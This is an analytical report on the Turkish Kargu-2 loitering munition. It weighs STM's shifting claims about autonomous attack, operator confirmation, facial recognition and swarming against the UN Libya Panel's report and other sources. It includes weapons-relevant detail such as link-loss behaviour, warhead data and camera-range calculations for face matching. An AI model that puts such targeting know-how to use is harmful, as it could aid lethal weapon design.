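# STM's conflicting claims about the Kargu-2 drone's autonomy and facial recognition

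## The Kargu-2 and the parts of an attack that can be automated

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, first exhibited by the Turkish defence company STM in 2017. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. The drone became known well outside the arms trade in 2021, when the Panel of Experts on Libya (the UN Panel), which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, suggested in its report S/2021/229 that the Kargu-2 had attacked there without operator control. STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, answered that an operator must press a button before the drone strikes. But STM had earlier advertised autonomous attack, and in 2019 Güleryüz's predecessor, Murat İkinci, had said the drone had facial recognition. Whether these statements contradict each other depends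 on which part of an attack each is about.

### STM and its two general managers

STM (Savunma Teknolojileri Mühendislik ve Ticaret) was founded in 1991. According to STM, the government's Defence Industry Executive Committee set it up to provide engineering and project management to the armed forces and the state's arms-procurement agency. That agency, now the Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), reports to the Turkish President.

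Sources disagree on how much of STM the state owns. In a June 2024 brochure, STM called SSB its "majority shareholder", and in a press release STM (2026) described itself as a subsidiary of the agency. But the Turkish Court of Accounts, Sayıştay (2025), put SSB's stake at 34%, which may be the largest single holding but is not a majority. Transparency International's *STM Savunma Teknolojileri Muhendislik ve Ticaret A.S* (2021) classed the company as a state-owned enterprise and listed the state's exact share as unknown. The state's control of STM is easier to establish. SSB buys weapons for the Turkish forces, including one from STM, and the head of SSB also chairs STM's board. Haluk Görgün took over both posts from İsmail Demir, according to TurDef's *Görgün STM's New Chairman of the Board*.

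İkinci had held important posts at STM since 2000, according to ITNetwork's *STM yeni dönemde de hız kesmiyor*, and was general manager when he made his 2019 and 2020 statements. He left in June 2020 to run the weapons maker Roketsan, as C4Defence reported in *New General Manager to ROKETSAN* (2020). Güleryüz, an engineer who had worked for Nokia in Finland and for the Turkish electronics company Aselsan, took over in July 2020. He still had the job on 1 October 2026, when he spoke to the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı for *STM, TOGAN-Mini İHA'yı göreve hazırlıyor*. He had become STM's assistant general manager for engineering and consultancy in January 2019, according to his conference biography, Uludağ Ekonomi Zirvesi's *Özgür Güleryüz*, so he was in senior management during İkinci's last year and a half.

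### The drone and its names

"Kargu" is Turkish for a mountain lookout tower. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017), a short report from an arms fair, already called the newly launched drone "Kargu 2" and, a few lines later, just "Kargu". STM now usually writes just "KARGU", for a heavier drone that flies longer than the one launched in 2017. The "2" therefore doesn't indicate a later or more autonomous model, and the two names don't by themselves show that there are two weapons. The Kargu FPV is a different drone. It weighs 3.65 kg, and its operator flies it through video goggles.

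The 2017 version weighed 6.2 kg and could fly for 10 minutes, up to 5 km away. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, lists a take-off weight of 7.7 kg and an endurance of 30 minutes. The control range is 6.5 km with the antenna built into the ground control unit and 10 km with an external one. STM's 2024 brochure lists the weight as 7.6 kg with the day camera and 7.8 kg with the thermal camera, and the defence publisher Janes gave the same figures that year. The standard warhead weighs 1.4 kg and throws out 840 metal fragments. STM also offers an armour-piercing warhead.

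A single soldier can carry and operate the system. The ground control unit is a 10.1-inch touchscreen tablet with a joystick, on which the operator sees the picture from the drone's camera. The operator can also call off a mission and bring the drone back, so a Kargu-2 that finds nothing to attack is not lost. At its cruising speed of 72 km/h the drone needs a little over eight minutes to cover 10 km. That leaves about 21 minutes for searching, or 13 if it has to come home. The final dive is much faster, up to about 150 km/h. (The product page has "km/s", an obvious slip; the leaflet STM's *KARGU*, from May 2026, has the right unit.)

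### One attack, step by step

First the drone has to get to the area. A person can steer it there with the joystick, or plan a route on the tablet and let the autopilot fly it. STM calls the second option "fully autonomous navigation". It is the least contentious kind of autonomy, because civilian drones navigate the same way when they survey crops.

Once the drone is over the area, the operator or software has to detect an object, which means noticing that part of the camera image is worth a closer look. The operator can do this by watching the screen, or software can scan each frame and draw a box around anything that stands out. Detection can also happen on a different aircraft. STM's reconnaissance drone Togan can estimate the coordinates of objects it detects, and its operator can pass them to a nearby Kargu-2 control station.

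Classifying the object means assigning it a category. An operator can do this by looking at a blurred shape and judging that it is a pickup truck. An image-recognition program can also do it, by comparing the shape with patterns from its training data and outputting a label, usually with a confidence score. The 2017 launch report mentions this kind of software and gives "vehicle" and "person" as examples.

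Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or person, and it is separate from labelling. If four trucks are on a road and one is an ambulance, labelling them all "truck" does not settle which to attack. The operator can choose by tapping one on the screen, or software could choose by following a rule such as "the nearest vehicle" or a list of priorities. STM sells at least one component with such a function. For its RF seeker, a sensor that fits on the Kargu-2 and homes in on radio transmissions, the company lists both "Automatic Target Selection" and a user-assisted kind. However, the seeker looks for transmitters, so the listing is not evidence of what the drone's camera software does.

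The next step is operator confirmation, a person's approval of a specific attack before the drone carries it out. On a simple system, one tap both selects the target and approves the attack, so the two steps are hard to tell apart. They become distinct when software selects a target, such as a truck, and the operator accepts or refuses it. How much of a check this provides depends on how long the operator has to look, how good the picture is, and whether one press releases one drone or twenty. Without confirmation, the drone would go straight from selecting a target to diving at it.

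The last step is to track the target and dive. A skilled pilot can do this by hand. Alternatively, software can find the selected object in each new video frame and steer the drone to keep the object centred, even if it moves. This is terminal guidance, automatic steering onto a target that the operator or the software has already selected. STM advertises it for the small FPV model as "Autonomous Terminal Diving With Computer Vision" in the leaflet *KARGU FPV*.

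STM uses the term "man-in-the-loop" for a design in which the operator carries out or approves each strike. Such a design can still automate parts of an attack, as the company's other products show. STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, a brochure of August 2021, applies the term to the mortar-dropping drone Boyga, for which the user picks a target on the screen and image-processing software then follows it. Once the user approves, the larger munition Alpagut, which STM is developing with Roketsan, attacks "autonomously", in the wording of the 2024 brochure. A company can therefore accurately describe the same strike as both man-in-the-loop and autonomous.

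### When the radio link fails

Suppose an operator sees an armoured vehicle on the tablet, taps it and confirms the strike. The drone starts its dive, but when it is 300 metres from the vehicle, an enemy jammer cuts the radio link. At 150 km/h the rest of the dive takes about seven seconds, during which the operator has no video and cannot steer. The onboard software keeps tracking the vehicle through the camera and steers the drone into it.

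The end of the dive was fully autonomous because no human could influence it. Target selection was not autonomous, since a person had chosen the vehicle, and a person had also approved the strike. When the link was lost, the operator could no longer abort the attack, so nobody could have stopped the drone if a child had run up to the vehicle in those seven seconds.

If the jamming starts five minutes earlier, before the operator has tapped anything, and the drone then picks out a vehicle and dives on it, software has selected the target and no one has approved the attack. That makes the same aircraft a different kind of weapon from one that completes an attack its operator approved. A designer can prevent both outcomes by programming the drone to break off and fly home whenever the link drops. STM's product page does not state which of these the Kargu-2 does. It does advertise dives while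 satellite navigation is jammed, but the drone uses satellite navigation to find its position, not to communicate with its operator.

A tracking error can fall between human and automated target selection. For example, the vehicle the operator marked may pass behind a barn, and the tracker may lock on to a similar one that comes out on the other side. The drone then hits something nobody chose, even though a person selected a target and confirmed the strike. Most people would call this a malfunction rather than autonomy.

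### Detecting a person and recognising a face

Person detection software recognises that an image contains a human being without identifying who it is. It works from the general shape of a body, often from far away, and marks soldiers, medics and farmers alike with a box labelled "person".

Facial recognition matches a face to a stored identity. The software finds the face, turns its features into a list of numbers, and compares that list with others computed from photographs of known people. This requires a picture sharp enough to show the features and a gallery of known faces loaded beforehand. Without the gallery, a drone could detect people but not recognise them.

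Recognising a face and detecting a human shape both belong to the classifying step, and neither determines who approves the strike. A drone could recognise a wanted man by his face and still wait for an operator's confirmation, or it could have no facial recognition and attack the first human shape it detects. İkinci's statement about faces and Güleryüz's about the button could therefore both be true or both be false.

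A swarm is a group of drones that communicate and divide tasks among themselves, for instance by splitting up an area to search. Twenty drones that merely fly at the same time, each on its own preplanned route, are not a swarm. A swarm may still need a person's approval for every dive.

### Can do it, sold to do it, has done it

Claims about the Kargu-2 also differ in whether they concern what the drone is able to do, what STM sells or configures it to do, or what it has done in combat to certain people on a certain day. For example, the drone's hardware and software together might be able to select and attack a person without help. STM could have that function working in its laboratory but lock it in every drone it delivers, or unlock it for one customer.

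Each claim needs its own evidence. A well-documented test would be strong evidence that the drone has an ability. The contract, the manual or the software settings could show how it was configured, and flight logs, recovered electronics or witnesses from the control station could show how it was used in combat. Güleryüz's remark about the button, read literally, is about configuration. It could be accurate for the drones STM was selling in 2021 without proving what a particular drone did in Libya a year earlier, possibly with other software. A customer's order for an autonomous mode also doesn't show that anyone ever switched it on.

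Two phrases common in writing about the drone obscure these distinctions. STM advertises the Kargu-2 as "combat proven", which means that soldiers have used it in war but doesn't indicate which functions they used. SavunmaSanayiST's *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone Loitering Munition System* reproduces an older product text that uses the phrase "both autonomous and manual modes" without specifying which steps the autonomous mode covers.

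Binnie's *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise* describes a video that Azerbaijan's defence ministry released in June 2024. A soldier unfolds the drone's rotors and orders the take-off from a handheld control unit, and later a vehicle blows up. Between these events the footage jumps, and the munition is never clearly visible. The video shows that a person launched the drone, but not who or what selected the vehicle.

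### Who said what, by date

- 2017: Army Recognition reports that the new drone works "in autonomous or manual modes" and classifies targets such as vehicles and persons.
- 2019: İkinci says that the drone has facial recognition.
- 2019 and 2020: STM's marketing and Turkish media credit it with autonomous attack and swarming.
- March 2021: The UN Panel suggests that the Kargu-2 attacked in Libya without operator control.
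- 2021: Güleryüz says that an operator must press a button before the drone strikes.
- August 2021: STM writes in its brochure that the strike is "fully performed by the operator", and refers to this as the man-in-the-loop principle.
- May 2026: STM issues a leaflet that mentions man-in-the-loop control only for attacks with the RF seeker.
- June 2026: STM has the 2021 sentence on its product page, together with a description of swarms that "operate autonomously, collaboratively, and safely".
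- 14 October 2026: Yeni Akit's *20 KARGU'luk sürü Ateş Serbest-2026 Tatbikatı'nda hedefleri gerçek mühimmatla imha etti* (2026) reports that a swarm of 20 Kargus attacked autonomously, under the control of one operator, in a live-fire exercise.

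## Autonomous attack and operator confirmation

Between late 2020 and mid-2021, STM stopped advertising the Kargu-2's attack as autonomous and began writing that a person carries out every strike. During the same months, the UN Panel delivered its report on Libya, and Güleryüz denied what the report suggested about the drone.

### Product texts from 2018 to 2020

*KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone*, on the trade site MilitaryLeak, reproduces an early STM text. STM wrote that a single soldier could operate the drone "in both autonomous and manual modes" against stationary or moving targets such as a vehicle or a person. Its listed features included an "autonomous and precise hit with minimal collateral damage" and "joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit". These phrases fit terminal guidance but don't cover target selection. STM also listed an in-flight abort, so it apparently expected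 an operator to be watching.

The political scientists Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, date an STM leaflet with the same title to February 2018. The name of the file they link to on STM's website begins with a timestamp for 22 January 2020, so STM was probably still distributing the leaflet two months before the Libyan offensive that the UN Panel described.

STM's *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020), an account of a factory visit, still used the name "Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone" in June 2020. But STM also included Togan, which carries no weapon, in its "autonomous" product line, so the word can't have meant autonomous attack when applied to the whole line.

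STM had toned the text down slightly by November 2020. The version in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* still has both modes and the "autonomous and precise hit", but it replaces "joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit" with "tracking moving targets", and "autonomous dispatch and operation algorithms" with algorithms for "navigation and control". It no longer mentions persons as targets. These changes came before the UN Panel's report of March 2021.

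### The new wording of 2021

STM had adopted the man-in-the-loop wording by 21 July 2021. In a press release that day, under the heading "Fully human-controlled Operations", STM (2021) wrote that human operators have complete control of each reconnaissance and strike mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". In the later brochure, whose file name suggests a date of August 2021, STM wrote that the operator "fully" performs the strike, and replaced the "autonomous and precise hit" with a "precision strike". The company therefore rewrote the text in the eight months after 23 November 2020, when sUAS News published the older version, unless sUAS News had copied text that was already out of date.

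The word "only" was an overstatement from the start. STM credits the drone's effectiveness partly to a target recognition system one paragraph earlier in the same press release, and target recognition is not navigation. The August and 2024 brochures also list "Automatic Target Recognition".

Bode and Watts think STM changed its language rather than its technology, probably because of the UN report. That is plausible, but the dates alone can't establish it. The July press release announced the drone's first export contract, so a foreign customer's wishes would explain the timing equally well. Some of the autonomy wording had also disappeared by November. STM may even have changed the drone, which it says it kept upgrading in response to user feedback. A dated copy of the new sentence from before March 2021 would rule out the UN report as the cause, and internal correspondence could confirm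 that the report was the cause.

STM has not used the sentence consistently since. Its 2024 brochure kept the man-in-the-loop principle but dropped the statement that the operator "fully" performs the strike. Its May 2026 leaflet, *Loitering Munition System KARGU*, omits the sentence, although STM still had it on the product page in June. A leaflet has less room than a web page, so the omission is weak evidence of a new policy.

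### What the UN Panel wrote

In late March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish advisers and weapons, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had been attacking the capital for almost a year. According to paragraph 63 of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The report says the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and describes this as "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

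In paragraph 64, the experts added that both kinds of aircraft kept harassing the retreating units, and that the combination was very effective against Haftar's Russian-made Pantsir S-1 anti-aircraft vehicles.

The combat drones included the Bayraktar TB2, a much larger aircraft that a crew flies from the ground. Because of the "or", the first sentence would still be true if TB2s had destroyed every convoy. The "or" is easy to miss. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, omits it and says that government forces used Kargu-2s to strike a retreating column.

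The phrase "such as" allows for other weapons too. The Panel listed the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar, among the arms that reached the government side. Bode and Watts (2023) note on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that many experts regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. Part of what the Panel wrote about autonomous weapons and air defences may therefore fit the Harpy better than the Kargu-2. But the Panel did not name the Harpy in paragraph 63. It also wrote that the Pantsirs suffered heavily even when their crews relied on optical sights, and a Harpy cannot home in on a Pantsir whose radar is off.

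The Panel also did not attribute any death to the Kargu-2. Paragraph 64 does contain the phrase "significant casualties", which Bode and Watts take to be about the battle, but grammatically it refers to the Pantsir systems. The international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone while operating unsupervised.

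"Programmed to attack" describes how the drone was set up rather than an attack that took place. "Without requiring" a link means that the drone could operate without one, though it may still have had one. This wording would fit a drone that completes an operator-confirmed dive after a jammer has cut the radio, or one whose operator had entered a position. According to Bode and Watts, STM's promotional video of April 2018 advertised the latter capability as the "ability to autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A drone in that mode needs no link after launch, but a person has still chosen where it will strike.

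The word "find" is hard to reconcile with terminal guidance alone, because a weapon that finds its target after launch must search for and choose it without the operator. If the Panel meant the word literally and was referring to the Kargu-2, it was describing software that selects targets. But "fire, forget and find" is a catchphrase, and the Panel introduced it with "in effect", as its own interpretation of the programming. "Remotely engaged" suggests instead that a person was involved from a distance.

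In its August 2021 brochure, STM advertised Kerkes, navigation software for places without satellite signals, and wrote that drones with it can perform missions "when RF communication is not possible". But the company described Kerkes as unfinished in both June 2020 and July 2021, so the software is poor evidence for what a Kargu-2 could do in Libya in the spring of 2020.

### The Panel's evidence

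The UN Panel gave no separate source for the sentence about programming. Its footnote 43, attached to the heading of the six-paragraph passage on how the war had changed, lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the Panel's own continuing analysis and "social media commentary". Any of these could be the source of the claim about the Kargu-2. The next sentence, about electronic jamming, has its own footnote ("Confidential source").

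The Panel referred readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic, for information on the Kargu-2. Table 4, which lists arms transfers to the Tripoli government, also includes the drone, with Turkey as the responsible state and 27 May 2020 as the "date identified". That is when the Panel identified the transfer, not the date of an attack. A remark in the table about wreckage imagery and a confidence level above 80 per cent seems to belong to the row for the Anka, another Turkish drone. Bode and Watts, like many others, date the Kargu-2 attack to March 2020, but the Panel gave no date for any such attack. It wrote only that the government announced its offensive on 27 March and that the pursuit of Haftar's forces came later.

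The experts wrote that they had kept to "the highest achievable standard of proof" although the pandemic restricted their travel. They reached Libya in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. Their task was to find out who was breaking the arms embargo, so they had to establish that Kargu-2s had come from Turkey but did not need to establish who or what had chosen the targets. Paragraph 63 is therefore better evidence that the drone was in Libya than of how it attacked.

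In paragraph 58, the Panel wrote that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had either not answered its questions about arms trafficking and supply chains or had answered without detail. It found that all three had repeatedly failed to comply with the Security Council resolution that required them to cooperate. Turkey's failure to give detailed answers made the supply route harder to trace, but it does not show that Turkey was hiding an autonomous attack mode, because the questions the Panel mentioned were about shipments.

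### Güleryüz, Demir and the military sources

In an interview published by Nikkei Asia on 20 June 2021 and relayed by EurAsian Times, Güleryüz denied that the drone uses autonomous technology to attack. He said an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the drone attacks. According to him, STM uses autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. "Autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet," he said, adding that people at STM think a human should be in the loop for ethical reasons.

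Bode and Watts, who call him Hakan Güleryüz, quote another sentence from the interview, in which he said it is "not possible for the drone to select a target and attack" unless an operator pushes the button.

Güleryüz didn't describe the sequence of steps, so it is not entirely clear what the button does. If the operator presses it after choosing a truck, the press is operator confirmation as defined earlier. If the press only releases the drone to look for a truck, it is closer to a launch command, and software chooses the target. Güleryüz's sentence is literally true in both cases, but his remarks about cancelling and about not being "there yet" make the first meaning much more likely.

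Three or four weeks later he repeated the denial in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. As quoted in Bode and Watts, he said that STM's autonomous technology was "mostly" for navigation as well as for "designating and differentiating" humans, animals and vehicles, and that the drone was therefore not capable of fully autonomous attacks. "Designating" may be a loose translation, since in military English designating a target usually means marking it for attack. An STM spokesperson later told the Associated Press that the Kargu-2 cannot attack until the operator tells it to, and called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified".

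İsmail Demir, then head of the procurement agency SSB, defended the drone differently. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But he said that Turkey never attacks a target it has not identified with complete certainty, and that the Turkish Armed Forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. He added that humans also control the flight to the target, which is hard to reconcile with the "fully autonomous navigation" in STM's brochure unless he meant that someone supervises it.

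Demir's assurance is about Turkish procedure. The UN Panel described a campaign by the Libyan government's forces with Turkish support but did not identify who operated the Kargu-2s. If the operators were Libyan, a Turkish rule about final orders may not have bound them.

Anonymous Turkish military sources gave a third account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been in action in Libya multiple times. They said the drones flew autonomously to the target area, and then operators on the ground decided whether to strike. They denied that anyone had allowed the drones to use artificial intelligence to select and hit targets.

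Güleryüz denied that the drone can select and attack a target on its own, while Demir and the military sources denied that anyone had used it that way. If the software lacks this capability, a future buyer who wanted it would need STM or someone else to write new code. If the software has it but the Turkish forces have a rule against using it, another army could allow it.

All of these people had reasons to protect the drone or the Turkish state. The military sources are slightly more credible than the others on one point, because they confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in combat in Libya even though this supported the Panel's finding of an embargo violation. That admission doesn't make their account of the operators true, and they gave no logs or recordings to support it.

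### Videos and independent studies

STM's 2018 video shows what seems to be the detection of a parked pick-up truck, followed by a strike on it. The company labels this "real time target detection", but the footage doesn't show whether an operator tapped the truck on a tablet, an operator entered its coordinates, or software chose it. Azerbaijan's 2024 footage also doesn't show how the target was chosen. STM (2025) says that six Kargu-2s in a later video attack "designated targets", which implies that the targets were picked beforehand but doesn't specify whether a person or software picked them. An uncut recording of the operator's tablet from detection to impact would be much more informative than these videos, especially alongside the control software's log.

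Independent researchers haven't had such material either. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from public sources and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. They conclude that the Kargu-2 may be technically able to track and strike targets autonomously, but that it remains unclear whether anyone used it that way in Libya. On the Red Cross blog, they write that some loitering munitions have a "latent capability" to attack without human assessment.

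Bode and Watts base their case for the capability on the UN report and STM's earlier advertising, which may not be independent of each other. The Panel did not explain how it knew about the programming. If it relied on STM's leaflet, or on commentary that repeated the leaflet, the two sources amount to one piece of evidence. Bode and Watts themselves warn that much of the public information on such weapons comes from a few sources, often with ties to the manufacturers.

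Nasu went further in the Lieber Institute article, calling the Kargu-2 "capable of selecting and engaging human targets" through machine-learning classification. But the STM wording he quotes is about algorithms on board the drone, and classifying an object is different from selecting it as a target.

### Which claims contradict each other

The 2018 claim of an "autonomous and precise hit" and Güleryüz's statement that an operator must press a button can both be true if the drone dives by itself after the operator presses it. The phrase "both autonomous and manual modes" is also compatible with his statement, since the autonomous mode could cover the flight, the dive or both.

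STM's July 2021 press release contradicts its 2018 leaflet, if the two describe the same version of the drone. The autonomous tracking, steering and hitting described in the leaflet go beyond the press release's "navigational purposes only". They also conflict with its claim that the operator "fully" performs the strike, unless performing it just means ordering it. Bode and Watts are therefore right that STM contradicted its earlier marketing, but the contradiction is certain only for terminal guidance, because the leaflet was too vague about target selection.

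The Panel's statement that the weapons needed no data link is compatible with the button press, because an operator could press the button before the link failed. It does not fit Güleryüz's assurance that the operator can cancel at any time, since a cancel command has to travel over the link. If the Kargu-2 continues its attack after losing the link, the operator can cancel only while the link works. If it breaks off whenever the link drops, the Panel was wrong about how this drone was programmed.

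If "find" is literal and applies to the Kargu-2, the Panel and the military sources cannot both be right about Libya, because an operator on the ground cannot decide on a strike when the drone picks its own target without a link. Güleryüz's claim that the drone cannot pick targets this way would also be false.

Güleryüz and Demir contradict each other if Demir meant that the Kargu-2 already had the function. If he meant that Turkish engineers could build it when asked, then "we can put this capability on the field" and "we are not there yet" are both true. The military sources' account fits either man's statement, because a drone that never selected a target in Libya may have lacked the function or had it switched off.

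## Facial recognition and swarming

The claim that the Kargu-2 can recognise faces seems to rest on one interview. In September 2019, İkinci told the Turkish daily Hürriyet about 30 upgraded drones that the army was to receive from 2020. Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019) relayed his remarks in English. According to that article, every drone in the squadron has artificial intelligence and facial recognition. İkinci also said that each drone has its own mission, and that if one breaks down or is attacked, the others "will be able to replace it".

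### A 70-kilogram drone

The article quotes İkinci as saying that the drones weigh "less than 70 kilograms each". That figure is about ten times too high for a weapon that one soldier carries. Daily Sabah (2017) had itself reported a weight of 6.3 kg two years earlier, and The War Zone's *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export*, from June 2020, puts the Kargu-2 at 15 pounds (6.8 kg). İkinci therefore probably said "less than 7 kilograms", and someone added a zero while producing the English text.

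The quoted range of 15 km is also too high if it means control range, which is at most 10 km in STM's current specifications. The battery would last for a 15 km flight, which takes twelve and a half minutes at cruising speed, but the operator would lose contact after 10 km. İkinci may have meant flying distance. His figure of 30 minutes in the air matches STM's.

Daily Sabah also says the 30 drones could destroy "an entire brigade and warship", without attributing the claim to anyone. A brigade has several thousand soldiers. According to The War Zone, one fragmentation warhead is effective against people within a circle about 20 feet across, so 30 of them would cover about 850 square metres, the area of two basketball courts. The warheads weigh 1.4 kg each, for a total of 42 kg. They might wreck a warship's radar but would be very unlikely to destroy the ship.

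İkinci may still have mentioned faces, but these mistakes show that somebody between him and the English reader was careless, even with a direct quotation. Daily Sabah paraphrased the part about facial recognition, so the article doesn't show which Turkish term he used. Turkish Minute later repeated the claim from Forbes, but it comes from the same interview, so it isn't a second source.

### No facial recognition in STM's documents

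STM doesn't mention facial recognition in its 2020 account of the factory visit, its 2024 brochure, its 2026 product page, or its press releases about swarm attacks in 2025 and 2026. *SÜRÜ İHA SİSTEMLERİ*, STM's Turkish leaflet on the Kargu-2 swarm, whose file name suggests it dates from October 2025, doesn't mention it either, though it lists fifteen capabilities, some as vague as "environmental awareness". STM also doesn't list any way to load the gallery of known faces that facial recognition needs.

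The demonstrations STM has described all targeted vehicles, groups of people or simply "designated targets". None involved finding a particular individual.

STM left facial recognition out of its description of the drone even before the UN Panel's report of March 2021 gave it good reason to keep quiet about a feature that sounds like an assassination tool. The account of the factory visit came out nine months before that report, when STM was still calling the drone autonomous, and in it STM credited the drone only with "advanced machine vision capabilities". Secrecy is not a good explanation for the omission, because STM's general manager would hardly have described a classified function to a national newspaper.

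STM's think tank, STM ThinkTech, published an article that opens with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about small drones that use facial recognition to find and kill people. The article also describes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, as able to identify people automatically. It is evidence that STM was interested in facial recognition, but not that the Kargu-2 had the software for it.

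### How many pixels a face takes up

The camera sets a limit on what any such software could do. In its 2024 brochure, STM gives the day camera's resolution as 720p, which normally means 1,280 by 720 pixels, and its optical zoom as 10x. The company doesn't publish the field of view, so the calculation has to assume one. At 60 degrees with the zoom at its widest, the camera covers a strip 115 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres:

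2 × 100 m × tan(30°) ≈ 115 m

Full zoom narrows the strip to 11.5 metres, so the image, which is 1,280 pixels wide, has about 111 pixels per metre. A face 16 cm wide then spans about 18 pixels, compared with fewer than two without zoom.

The same sum for other distances, at full zoom and with a standing person 1.7 metres tall, gives:

| Distance | Width of the face | Height of the body |
|---|---|---|
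| 50 m | 35 pixels | 377 pixels |
| 100 m | 18 pixels | 188 pixels |
| 300 m | 6 pixels | 63 pixels |
| 500 m | 4 pixels | 38 pixels |

The number of pixels needed for a match depends on the software. If the rough minimum is 40 pixels across the face (another assumption), the drone would have to come within about 44 metres. With a narrower lens, 40 degrees at its widest, the limit would be 70 metres. Both distances are best cases that assume a sharp image of someone facing the camera. From overhead, the camera mostly captures hair and helmets, and vibration blurs the image at full zoom.

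A quadcopter can hover 44 metres from someone while its software compares faces, although the person may well notice it. During the final dive, at 150 km/h, the drone covers the last 44 metres in about one second, which leaves almost no time to compare faces.

Army Recognition reported a 30x zoom on the version launched in 2017, which would triple the pixel counts if the resolution and widest view were the same. The reconnaissance drone Togan has a 30x zoom and a 1080p camera. Assuming the same 60-degree widest view, it would get about 80 pixels across a face at 100 metres. Togan would therefore have been better than the Kargu-2 for finding individuals by their faces, but STM lists only detecting, classifying and tracking objects as its image-processing functions.

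The Kargu-2's camera could therefore support facial recognition at short range and in good conditions. The calculation cannot show whether anyone wrote the software or which camera the 2019 drones carried.

### Did İkinci mean person detection?

One possible explanation is that İkinci, Hürriyet or Daily Sabah described person detection as facial recognition. This would fit what STM was advertising. According to the 2017 launch report, the drone classified targets as vehicles or persons, and Güleryüz later spoke of distinguishing humans from animals and vehicles. It would also fit the camera's resolution, since at 300 metres a body appears 63 pixels tall and a face six pixels wide.

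STM's vocabulary makes such a mix-up easier. Its Turkish swarm leaflet lists *teşhis* among the things the software does with objects. The word means identification or diagnosis, and Turkish speakers also use it when a witness picks out a suspect. The nearly identical list on STM's English product page uses "recognition", and the 2024 brochure uses "identification". A reader who sees these words in a sentence about people could easily think of faces, although STM is writing about objects.

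On the other hand, the usual Turkish term for facial recognition, *yüz tanıma*, contains the word for "face", and a translator is unlikely to have added that word. If İkinci used the term, he may have been describing a laboratory experiment or a plan, or he may have exaggerated. Hürriyet's Turkish wording would show whether the reference to faces was introduced in translation. To establish that the function existed, STM would have to provide further evidence, such as a test in which the drone picks one known person out of several.

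### From prototypes to six drones

İkinci's remark about drones replacing one another has a much better documented history. Around the end of 2017, STM ThinkTech wrote that STM aimed to turn its new drones into prototypes of highly intelligent swarms during 2018. The first trials took place in 2019, according to the news agency Anadolu's June 2020 account of the factory visit.

In the English version of that account, the Kargu-2 can work in a swarm "of up to 20". In the Turkish version, reproduced in Haber.aero's *Otonom drone Kargu’da hedef ihracat*, STM has already made more than 20 drones work as a swarm. Both versions add that STM was still improving the algorithms. The Turkish version gives a clearer timetable, in which the armed forces would begin to receive drones with the full swarm capability one to one and a half years after the Kerkes navigation project ended. That project was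 still unfinished in July 2021, so on STM's schedule the armed forces could not have received the full capability before the middle of 2022.

Neither version explains what the 20 drones did together in 2019. They may have shared targets or only kept formation without colliding. In June 2020, The War Zone treated swarming as unfinished and said it was unclear how closely STM meant to network the drones.

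Four years later, in its 2024 brochure, STM presented swarm software called Bumin, with functions such as "Target Sharing" and "Swarm Attack", but added that research and "productization" were continuing. The company released its video of a swarm attack in July 2025, with six drones rather than 20. According to STM, the drones find a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel, and the swarm splits automatically. Three drones with anti-personnel warheads dive towards the people, and three with armour-piercing warheads head for the vehicle.

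### Three attacks with 20 drones

The first test with live munitions followed in January 2026 on a firing range at Polatlı, near Ankara. According to a press release from STM (2026), 20 Kargu-2s flew to the area by themselves, split into groups for three targets and attacked at the same moment "upon a single operator command". STM also wrote that the system kept the mission going "even when certain elements became inoperative", roughly as İkinci had promised in 2019. If the company meant this literally, some of the 20 drones failed on the way, although STM otherwise reported only direct hits.

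On 20 May 2026 a swarm of 20 attacked again, at night, during EFES-2026, a large Turkish military exercise near İzmir. STM (2026) called it the world's first live-ammunition swarm attack within a military exercise. Kartal (2026), citing an STM statement, reported in *STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu* that the company repeated the attack in October at another exercise, Ateş Serbest-2026. There the swarm split into two groups of ten and attacked targets representing enemy infantry.

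All three accounts come from STM, which sells the drone. Ministers and generals watched the attacks, so STM is unlikely to have invented them. But it published no figures for missed targets, wrong classifications or drones that failed to explode, and it does not mention jamming during any of the attacks. The demonstrations also show little about what the drone could do in 2020, because STM was still promising the full swarm capability then.

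STM turned swarming into a product that it advertises at length, with films and lists of functions. It does not appear to mention facial recognition, the subject of İkinci's other claim. STM would probably have mentioned it somewhere if it had got the technology to work.

### What the swarm does by itself

STM says that, besides flying in formation, the drones in the swarm detect and classify objects, share the results, rank the targets and divide them up. According to the company, the swarm has no central control unit, and each drone can "independently make mission decisions". The operator can add or remove drones during the flight, and the swarm then divides the work again.

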